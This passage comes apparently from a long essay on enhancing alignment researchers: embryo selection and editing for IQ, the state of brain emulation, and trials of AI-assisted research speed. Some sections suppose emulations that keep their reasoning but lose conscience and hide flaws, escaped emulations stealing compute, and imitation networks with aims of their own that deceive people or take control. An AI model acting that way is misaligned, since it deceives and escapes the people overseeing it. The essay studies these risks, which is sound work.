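| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | With ten edits |
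|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Advocates of enhancement cite this work, but intelligence would probably respond to editing more like depression than like heart disease. The largest gains came from rare protective variants that most people lack, and researchers have found no common variants with comparable effects on intelligence. If a variant explained 0.05 per cent of the variance, the upper limit, and its two versions were equally common, each favourable copy would add about half an IQ point. An average embryo would have one unfavourable copy of each such variant, so correcting ten of them would add less than 5 points. A gain of 30 to 50 points would take roughly 60 to 100 edits even if every variant had an effect that large. Most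 have much smaller effects, so the actual number would be in the hundreds.

Editing would also require identifying the causal variants. Selection works on long stretches of DNA, so a marker with no effect of its own is usually inherited along with the causal variant. Editing only the marker would achieve nothing. For a trait like IQ, a laboratory that misidentified half of its targets would lose half the gain, if all the targets had equal effects. For disease, the loss can be proportionally larger. When Visscher and colleagues assumed that the two most important variants for coronary artery disease had been misidentified, the reduction in risk fell from 32-fold to 9.5-fold.

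*Multiplex Gene Editing* points out that making several edits at once is not hard in itself, and Visscher and colleagues mention systems that can make dozens. Making hundreds in an embryo without damaging it is far beyond present methods. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become feasible in about 30 years, and warn that an edit that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. A reply in the same journal, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), argued that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. The reply was about preventing serious illness, and the case for accepting such risks is weaker in a healthy embryo.

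### Benson-Tilsen's 50 points

Benson-Tilsen argues for strong enhancement with a simple calculation. A polygenic score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ explains more than 1/9 of it, so the score's correlation with IQ, which is the square root of that share, is more than 1/3. Raising an embryo's score by 10 SD would therefore raise its expected IQ by at least 10 × 1/3 = 3.3 SD, or 50 points.

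This would be strong enhancement, but it is less than half Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 SD (IQ 205). The result also depends heavily on the correlation used, which is 0.4 in the longer treatment.

| Correlation with IQ | Gain from 10 SD of selection | Selection needed to gain 7 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (public score between twins) | 23 points | 47 SD |
| 0.33 (tsvibt) | 50 points | 21 SD |
| 0.40 (longer treatment) | 60 points | 18 SD |
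| 0.45 (commercial score between siblings) | 68 points | 16 SD |

Choosing very able parents would reduce the increase needed to reach the target. If both had an IQ of 145 and half of their advantage carried over, their child would start from an expected IQ of 122. Some children would also score far above the average by chance. Among 1,000 children with an average IQ of 150 and an SD of 14 points, about two would score above 190. If alignment needs only a few extremely able people, a programme could produce some of them even if the children's average IQ fell short of its target.

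The calculation assumes that the variants in the score cause the difference, rather than partly reflecting family background. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this and says the estimates would have to fall in proportion to any part of the correlation that isn't causal. If half of the correlation came from family background, the 50 points would shrink to 25.

It also assumes that the effects keep adding up. They seem to within the normal range, where the twin study found no sign that prediction weakened or strengthened at very high or very low scores. But a sample of a few thousand people contains hardly anyone more than 4 SD above the average. A score 10 SD above the average would occur naturally about once in 10²³ births, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

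Such a genome is less strange than it sounds. If 10,000 places in the genome each had a favourable and an unfavourable version, equally common and all with the same effect, an average person would have 10,000 favourable copies out of a possible 20,000, with an SD of about 71. Someone 10 SD above the average would have about 10,700, which is 54 per cent instead of 50. Each favourable version would already be common in healthy people, and only the combination would be new. But the same reasoning gives absurd answers when taken further. With all 20,000 favourable copies and a correlation of 1/3, the predicted IQ is about 800. One advocate who calculated a figure of 1,700 in a similar way conceded that such a person might not be possible.

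### Chickens and biological limits

Animal breeding is the main evidence that selection can take a trait far outside its natural range. Advocates point out that modern chickens are about 40 SD heavier than their wild ancestors. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older birds weighed 0.9 kg and the newer ones 4.2 kg. Breeders produced this increase largely by recombining genetic variants that chickens already had.

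Breeding chickens for fast growth harmed their health. Toby Knowles and colleagues examined 51,000 British meat chickens in 2008 and found that more than a quarter walked badly at about 40 days old. Advocates of selecting for intelligence reply that breeders willingly accepted worse health for faster growth, and could have struck a better balance. This is reasonable, since a programme could also select for health, but it would then select less strongly for intelligence.

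A more serious difference is that chicken breeders weighed the birds in every generation and bred only from those that survived and reproduced, so they had a chance to notice harmful combinations of variants. A laboratory that raised an embryo's score by 10 SD in a dish would skip all those tests, and the first evidence of a problem would be a sick child. It would also be predicting the trait rather than measuring it. Letting a generation of children grow up between steps would be safer but would take most of a century.

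Intelligence may also be more like running speed, which bones and muscles limit, than like weight. Breeders have selected racehorses for speed for three centuries, yet winning times in England's classic races hardly improved for much of the twentieth century. Intelligence may face similar physical limits, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

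Benson-Tilsen discusses a general form of this worry called Algernon's law. If evolution could easily have made people more intelligent but did not, greater intelligence probably reduced survival or reproduction in some way. The argument has several exceptions. Evolution never finished removing slightly harmful mutations, and drawbacks that mattered to our ancestors, such as a brain that needs more food, may no longer matter. People with IQs of 150 already exist and are mostly healthy, so biology doesn't rule out a gain of 50 points for an average embryo. There is no similar evidence for an IQ of 205, because there are no people at that level to study.

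### What else would change

Many variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for intelligence would change other traits too. The commercial score's makers looked for harmful side effects in American children aged nine and ten. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, fewer unusual experiences of the kind that can precede psychosis, and no more autistic traits than others. But schizophrenia usually develops in adulthood, so the study couldn't rule out a higher risk of it.

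Large genetic studies have found that variants linked to longer education and higher intelligence overlap somewhat with those linked to autism. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* found this link even between siblings, with the sibling who had more autism-linked variants tending to have slightly higher general ability at 16. Schizophrenia-linked variants were associated with worse spatial ability at 19, but this result was not reliable once the researchers accounted for the number of tests they had run.

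Using a score that relies on education data, as Lin and Plomin's does, could raise the risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder along with intelligence. In 2021 Perline Demange and colleagues separated the genetic influences on education into a part that also affects test performance and a part that doesn't. The second part, which may reflect motivation and persistence, was associated with a higher risk of both disorders.

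Weak links like these hardly matter when parents choose among ten embryos, but they could matter a lot under strong selection. Suppose a disorder affects 1 per cent of people, and each SD on the intelligence score raises the underlying tendency towards it by 0.05 SD. Raising the score by 1 SD would increase the risk to about 1.1 per cent, and raising it by 10 SD would increase the risk to 3.4 per cent. A laboratory could counter this by also selecting against the disorder, but only if the link were already known.

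Selecting for kindness would be much harder than selecting for IQ. In 2025 Ted Schwaba and colleagues published a genetic study of personality in up to 1.1 million people. Common variants explained only 5 to 9 per cent of the variance in each of the five main traits, including agreeableness, the closest to kindness. Even a perfect score built from those variants would have a correlation of at most about 0.3 with the trait, and current scores do worse. The study relied mostly on people's descriptions of themselves, and an agreeable person would not necessarily refuse absolute power. Selecting for wisdom would be harder still, because there is no accepted test for it. In the longer treatment, Benson-Tilsen asks for more data on personality and names courage and curiosity as traits worth predicting.

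Selecting for two traits also yields less of each. If a laboratory can achieve 10 SD of selection and divides it equally between two unrelated scores, each rises by about 7 SD. In Benson-Tilsen's calculation, the gain in IQ falls from 50 points to 35. If the kindness score correlated at 0.1 with actual kindness, the child would be only 0.7 SD kinder than average.

Such a child also has no earlier self to compare with, so no one could check the child for value drift as they could check Anna. Parents, teachers and ordinary siblings would have to judge whether the child's concern for others had developed normally. Visscher and colleagues warn that people with a radically different psychology might develop very different values from ours. Growing up in an ordinary family should reduce this danger, and a gain of 50 points would leave most children within the range of minds that parents and teachers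 have met.

### The science, companies and law in late 2026

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods for sale. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus offers intelligence predictions along with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that professional bodies have called such promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, worries that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

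Repeated selection depends on making eggs and sperm in the laboratory, which scientists have done in mice. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's team even made eggs from the cells of male mice, but only 7 of 630 embryos became pups. Human cells are harder to work with. In 2024 Mitinori Saitou's team guided human stem cells through an early stage in which they erase their old chemical marks, and grew them in large numbers, but the cells were still far from mature eggs or sperm. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised the 82 eggs that resulted. About 9 per cent developed for six days, all with abnormal chromosomes. Each egg made this way requires a donated egg, so the method wouldn't suit a laboratory that wanted thousands of eggs.

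In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Several American start-ups entered the field of embryo editing in 2025. One, Preventive, raised about $30 million and said it would work only on preventing disease. Chase Denecke, who co-wrote the proposal to edit adult brains, runs another, Bootstrap Bio. Also in 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international ban on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

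In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies relevant to editing human embryos in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of such pregnancies since 2015, which blocks the trials without making editing a crime.

Countries differ much more over embryo selection. American federal law doesn't stop parents from choosing an embryo by predicted IQ. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious inherited conditions, and forbids them to use laboratory-grown eggs or sperm in treatment. But in December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that some British patients were asking clinics for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for ranking.

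Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 per cent of people in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. They expect that if some countries allowed it, others might feel pressure to follow to avoid falling behind.

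## Progress in brain emulation and the risk of partial success

Gene editors would have to predict what kind of mind a new genome will produce, whereas an emulation would copy an existing mind. Nobody has fully emulated even a worm. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of worms and fruit flies and built models that reproduce some of their behaviour, but the leading models can't learn. A human emulation that was only partly right might reason well and still not want what the original person wanted. AI companies might also find uses for such a program long before it was good enough to trust.

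### From a living brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to respond as the brain would, while an emulation must do so for the same internal reasons, down to some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or say that it had none.

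While the animal is alive, researchers record its neurons' activity, usually by making active neurons glow, and switch some neurons on or off with light to see how the others respond. After it dies, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. People correct the software's mistakes to produce the finished map of connections, called a connectome.

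A connectome doesn't show how each cell behaves. Suppose a neuron fires when its charge reaches 10, and loses half its charge between signals. If each signal adds 6, the charge rises from 6 to 9 to 10.5, and the neuron fires on the third signal. If each signal adds 4, the charge levels off at 8 and the neuron never fires, although the wiring is the same. Modellers have to infer such numbers from recordings, or from the size of a synapse and the proteins in it.

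They then run all the cells together, ideally inside a simulated body, and compare the result with the living animal. The best test is against recordings that were not used to build the model.

### Worms, flies and mice

Zanichelli and colleagues report very uneven progress. The table combines their figures with a few from other sources.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once in a living animal |
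|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | All imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Small samples, during medical treatment |

Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, but forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a model nervous system that can make a simulated body crawl, but it gets no sensory feedback from the body. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues included this feedback in BAAIWorm, which zigzags through a simulated environment towards a chemical. BAAIWorm has 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only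 if it includes at least 90 per cent.

Even a complete wiring diagram would have left out the chemicals that neurons release to reach cells they have no connection with. In 2023 Randi and colleagues switched on individual neurons in worms' heads and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Because of these chemicals, the signals often differed from what would be expected from the wiring. Worms make more than 300 of them, called neuropeptides, and no simulation of the worm includes them.

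Fly models have been more successful. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues modelled a whole adult fly brain. They gave every neuron the same simple firing rule, much like the one in the example above. The neurons differed only in their wiring, taken from the connectome, and in the chemical each one probably releases. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly identified other neurons that respond to sugar and help start feeding. It also reproduced a circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. This suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal of simple, fast behaviour.

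Two other teams used machine learning to supply what the connectome lacked. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues kept the real wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown parameters until the model could detect movement in videos. Many of the model's neurons then behaved as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues silenced one type of visual neuron at a time in courting male flies and recorded how the courtship changed. They then trained an artificial network so that removing the matching part changed its behavior in the same way.

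In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model can't form memories because it has no rules for changing its synapses. In September Google and the research institute HHMI Janelia presented a map of over 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which is illustrated in Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that engineers soon had the map playing the video games Doom and Super Mario 64.

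These demonstrations looked more impressive than they were. Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly appears to play a rhythm game, but its maker admitted that it had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. AI has since made tracing much more accurate, and the full cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects.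 At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

Even with ample funding, scientists could not record every neuron in a living human brain, though they could take as long as they liked to photograph a dead one. They would therefore have to learn from small animals how a cell's structure determines its behaviour. Nobody knows how well those rules would apply to humans.

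### What would have to keep changing

A working brain changes itself as it runs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo sceptical of emulation as a route to safe AI, groups these changes by how long they take.

| Process | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Neurons respond to signals | Milliseconds |
| Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken | Up to a few seconds |
| Synapses change strength lastingly | Minutes to hours |
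| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks |

Scientists understand the brain's fast processes best, and most models leave out the slow ones. An emulation built this way would be "frozen". It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. A frozen alignment researcher could answer a question but couldn't learn from the answer, and might lose track of a proof before finishing it.

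The slow processes are hard to study because the microscopes that show single synapses in detail work only on dead tissue, so a researcher can't photograph the same synapse again later to see how it has changed. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, and destroying batches at set times to examine them. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would need, but a million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

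Motivation is a separate difficulty. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), and a "Steering Subsystem", which contains the core of people's innate drives. Much of the steering system is deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, so scientists who understood one patch would understand a lot about the rest. The steering system has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes estimates that scientists work out about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, working out 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

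Other neuroscientists may divide the brain differently, but some parts would still be harder to copy than others. Microscopes can image single neurons in a living brain only to a depth of about a millimetre, and a rule learned from one patch of cortex would not help model a group of cells that exists nowhere else. A project could therefore copy the parts that support reasoning much sooner than the parts that make someone care about other people.

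### Intact reasoning with altered values

A brain injury can change how people make choices without impairing their reasoning. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant who lost part of the front of his brain when surgeons removed a tumour. He still did very well on intelligence tests and could discuss moral problems sensibly, but he went bankrupt after going into business with a disreputable partner, and could not keep a job. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage in a similar place. The patients had normal intelligence, but they were more likely than other people to say they would personally kill someone to save several others.

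An emulation could end up in a similar condition through a copying error. Suppose a researcher could save two years of work by hiding a design flaw from her colleagues. She gives the time saved a weight of 10 and the guilt she would feel a weight of 15, so she tells them. Her emulation predicts every consequence as accurately as she does but feels only 60 per cent of the guilt. That reduces the weight of the guilt to 9, so the emulation hides the flaw. The two would score the same on tests of mathematics, memory and general knowledge.

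Errors in the slow processes could have the same effect without damaging any one structure. The memo points out that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes can alter mood, memory and personality. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone who has taken a drug for years. It would be recognisably the same person, but might learn and react to insults or failure differently.

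The memo's author also thinks it quite possible that an emulation would be "effectively drunk or insane". That would at least be obvious, whereas it would be harder to notice that a clear-headed copy had become a little colder, especially with no living original to compare it with. Friends and relatives could interview the copy, but it would remember how the original used to answer them and could give the same answers even if it had changed.

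*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a 2019 workshop at which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn raised the possibility of an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that are not quite human. If an emulation gained an advantage by losing part of its humanity, its makers might not want to correct the error.

Experimenters can test a mouse emulation by comparing how it and a real mouse learn a maze. They have no equivalent test for what an emulated alignment researcher would do with control of a superintelligence. Success with mice would be good evidence that the method copies learning and memory, but much weaker evidence that it copies a person's conscience.

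### Benson-Tilsen's case against the research

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026) argues that trying to build a human brain emulation is harmful by default, although Benson-Tilsen thinks a true one would probably be worth its risks. The danger comes from partial emulations, programs that reproduce some of what makes a brain intelligent without reproducing the person. Even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron could count as a partial emulation.

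Partial emulations will almost certainly come first, because some features of a brain are much harder to copy than others. Once a project can copy part of a mouse's cortex, capabilities researchers could take the model, make it far larger, and train it with ordinary machine learning. They would need only whatever lets a brain learn, not the mouse's drives or memories, and they have plenty of money and experience for turning such a component into a product.

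Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems of emulation would be bad, while solving nearly all of them would be great. Suppose a project has a chance *p* of producing a full emulation, which would lower the risk of human extinction by *B*. The partial emulations it makes on the way raise that risk by *H*, whether or not it finishes. The project reduces the risk overall only if

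*pB* > *H*.

If *p* is 5 per cent and the partial emulations add 1 percentage point of risk, a full emulation would have to reduce risk by more than 20 percentage points to make up for it. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why someone can want full emulation and still oppose trying to develop it.

Machine learning makes the problem worse. When researchers can't measure how part of a brain works, they can train that part until the whole model performs well, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with the fly's visual system. But there are usually many ways to perform a task, and training may find one the brain doesn't use. That is acceptable in a model of fly vision, but a human emulation built this way could behave like the person for 30 seconds, then learn from experience in an inhuman way and gradually become a different mind. Each gap the makers fill by training gives them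 less reason to expect the emulation to have human values.

Benson-Tilsen also considers ways to avoid partial emulations. A secret project could try to build a full emulation without publishing anything, but the work would probably take many people many years, and ideas would leak when staff changed jobs. A project could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but it would still have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece. Or it could settle for a frozen emulation, which leaves out the brain's learning rules, but Benson-Tilsen thinks that a mind accurate for one minute would be about as useful as a present-day language model.

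A longer-lasting emulation might be more useful. In the discussion under the article, one reader asked how long each copy would have to last for a large organisation of short-lived copies, passing problems to one another, to protect the world from AI within five years. Benson-Tilsen was quite sceptical about two minutes, found five or ten hours "plausible-ish", and thought a month would probably be enough. These are guesses, but a frozen emulation could not work for nearly as long as a month, because the copy would have to learn.

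### Replies, and the exceptions Benson-Tilsen allows

In the same discussion, Byrnes agreed that a project aimed at a full human emulation would be dangerous. But he strongly supports mapping the brain's wiring, or connectome, because he expects it to help alignment much more than capabilities. He believes AI companies would most want the cortex's learning method, which neuroscientists have already studied in tens of thousands of papers. A connectome would add little to these, since it shows the brain at a single moment and not how it learns. It would be much more useful for the steering system, where it could show which groups of cells deserve close study. If researchers learned how human brains produce compassion, they might be able to build something similar into an AI.

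Byrnes also doubts that anyone could run a useful emulation without understanding it. He points out that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 game Pong at normal speed if it had to simulate every transistor in a chip. The fly models are a partial counterexample, because Shiu and colleagues got useful predictions from very simple simulated neurons. But predicting which cells respond to sugar is much easier than making a program that can discover something new.

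Benson-Tilsen finds the case for connectomes only slightly convincing. AI safety researchers have often accepted a small gain for capabilities in return for a larger gain for alignment, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the results have been bad. On this argument, people who can't tell good trades from bad ones should avoid them all, even though some are probably good. Byrnes replied that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, but not to reject them all. His view seems more reasonable for basic mapping, where people can at least ask what a map would add to existing knowledge of the cortex. Benson-Tilsen's caution is more persuasive for a project that must eventually copy the whole brain.

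Another objection is that a leak would hardly matter because AI companies are advancing quickly without brain emulation. Benson-Tilsen replies that emulation is worth pursuing only if a human brain can do something important that AI can't yet do. In that case, a project would put that ability into a computer before it had emulated a complete person. This is a good answer to people who want emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to people such as Salamon and Shulman, whose case depends largely on human motives. Even they, though, need emulations capable enough to solve alignment.

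The argument becomes stronger under an enforced pause. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre but would find it much harder to stop neuroscientists from publishing ideas about how brains learn. Emulation research could then become a legal way to continue AI research. Benson-Tilsen says that one company, Flourish, already has about $500 million and employs a neuroscientist who wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

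Others expect much smaller effects. At the 2019 workshop, the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, who has studied emulation since the 2000s, concluded that emulation research might not help AI researchers very much. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, though its author says the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendix containing that estimate. The estimate also describes the average result of a modest investment, whereas Benson-Tilsen is mainly worried about a project that gets most of the way to a human mind. Both could be right, because most projects may produce nothing useful to AI researchers even if a nearly successful one would help them a great deal.

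Benson-Tilsen says these opinions are recent, admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience, and lists several ways the argument could fail. Capabilities researchers might find partial emulations harder to use than expected. A frozen emulation might be useful and fairly easy to make. Or a company such as Flourish might work out the dangerous parts first but not yet have turned them into a powerful AI. In that case, an emulation project would have little left to leak, and it could make sense to hurry.

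### The order of research and computer security

Sandberg had examined the dangers earlier with Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They write that the risk probably depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. If scanning and neuroscience were ready first, the early emulations would be few and expensive, and society would have time to adapt as hardware improved. If fast computers came first, many emulations could appear almost as soon as one worked.

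They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If only one or two people had been scanned, those people would have much more influence. But Byrnes thinks an emulation would have to depend on understanding the brain, and anyone who scanned first might miss a chemical that turned out to matter only after the scan had destroyed the brain.

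Eckersley and Sandberg give particular weight to computer security. Whoever controls the processors that emulations run on controls how many exist and what happens to them. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can reliably protect their computers. If they can't, a hostile government or an escaped emulation could steal processing time to run copies, and emulation would be more likely to upset the balance of power between countries.

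Current estimates suggest that early emulations would be hard to steal. According to the 2026 memo, an emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of the H100 chips that AI companies widely use, and its state would fill 3 to 5 petabytes of memory. Copying 4 petabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 37 days, which gives a careful owner time to notice. Better compression or a faster connection would shorten that time, and a partial emulation of one small region could be small enough to steal on a memory stick. The memo also estimates a top speed of about five times human speed, so the thousandfold speed-up that Salamon considered would need very different hardware.

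Security also affects whether researchers should share their work. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness would make emulation safer if computers can be secured, and may make it more dangerous if they can't. They lean towards thinking computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open science and open-source software. Benson-Tilsen's argument counts against openness even if every computer is secure, because capabilities researchers could use what neuroscientists published without stealing anything. Openness would stop any one group from having the only emulations, but it would also give everyone access to partial emulations.

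### Learning a person from their behaviour

Another proposal would train a neural network to predict what a person does in many situations, until it had in effect learned to be that person, without slicing up the brain. Its supporters see alignment as a slow kind of uploading, in which an AI serves someone well because it contains an increasingly accurate copy of them. They divide this idea into claims about whether an emulation is sufficient for alignment and whether it is necessary.

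| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about the original person | An emulation can share the original person's aims almost perfectly |
| Upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to align a smarter agent with someone unless it is built around an emulation of them | Only an emulation can be a perfectly aligned successor |

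Weak sufficiency is easy to believe, since few people would want to kill the person they were copied from. But it isn't enough for alignment research, because an emulation could protect its original and still harm everyone else. Strong sufficiency would give the original person an ally, which is good for the world only if that person's aims are good.

The necessity claims are more doubtful. Two people can work faithfully towards the same cause without being copies of each other. If an AI can follow instructions safely without human-like motives, as Carlsmith thinks possible, it doesn't need to contain its user either. Any capable AI would probably build a detailed model of the people it deals with, but it could use that model to deceive them. What matters is whether the AI uses the model to decide what to aim for.

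Simple imitation also has a technical problem. An actor improvising a character has to produce only one believable line, but a network that learns by prediction has to estimate how likely the real person was to say each of thousands of possible lines. That can be harder than being the person, so training might produce a system that is more intelligent than the person, imitates them very well, and might have aims of its own.

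Supporters hope to avoid this by giving the network recordings of the person's brain as well as their behaviour. If the recordings nearly determine what the person will do next, predicting the person is no harder than copying them. But a network given a recording from the moment of decision could read the choice from it. The trainers would therefore supply older and older recordings, so that the network had to reproduce more of the thinking in between. They would also start with an untrained network, because a large language model already has abilities and habits that the person lacks. They would have to design the training so that the network predicts only the person, not the world around them, which supporters admit may be difficult.

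Behaviour alone contains much less information than a brain. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human output, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day produces about 6 billion bits in 30 years. By the memo's estimate, the synapses in a human brain hold about 17 million billion bits, nearly 3 million times as much. Much of that detail may not matter, and brain recordings would narrow the gap, but many different minds could fit the same 30 years of behaviour.

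Those minds would all act as the person had in past situations, but could act differently from one another in new ones. Neural networks often fail in situations unlike their training, and researchers have no reliable way to predict how. A network might learn to answer emails, criticise proofs and comfort a friend exactly as a careful researcher would, but those examples would not show what she would do if she could take control of a superintelligence and nobody could stop her.

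## Trials and field data on researchers who use AI

People who use AI to help them think are the only enhanced researchers anyone can study today, and there are already many of them. AI tools now clearly speed up coding and experiments. The evidence on how they affect judgement is mixed, and some trials suggest that people learn less when AI does part of their work. AI can also change people's opinions, at least temporarily. Very little of this evidence comes from alignment research.

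### Speed in programming and AI research

In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. Joel Becker and colleagues took 246 real tasks and decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

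The models in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second experiment later in 2025 and estimated that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for programmers from the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits, though either result could have been due to chance. The real savings were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The first trial is still useful evidence about self-knowledge, because experienced programmers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by 39 percentage points.

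OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its coding agents, AI systems that program by themselves, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

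Agents also needed a lot of direction. In an earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI calculated that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Yet people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

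Faster tasks don't necessarily make a whole field move faster. To measure the wider effect, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

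METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.6. The 1.6 figure is for capabilities research, and nobody appears to have published a similar one for alignment. In the earlier example, alignment needed 60 more years of work and superintelligence needed 20. If AI makes capabilities research 1.6 times as fast, it would have to make alignment research more than 4.8 times as fast for alignment to come first.

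Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much AI can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks models could complete, as estimated from benchmark scores, with the lengths recorded internally at OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At that reliability, a model that seemed able to do a 40-hour task would manage only about an hour of real research.

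### Alignment research and other work that is hard to check

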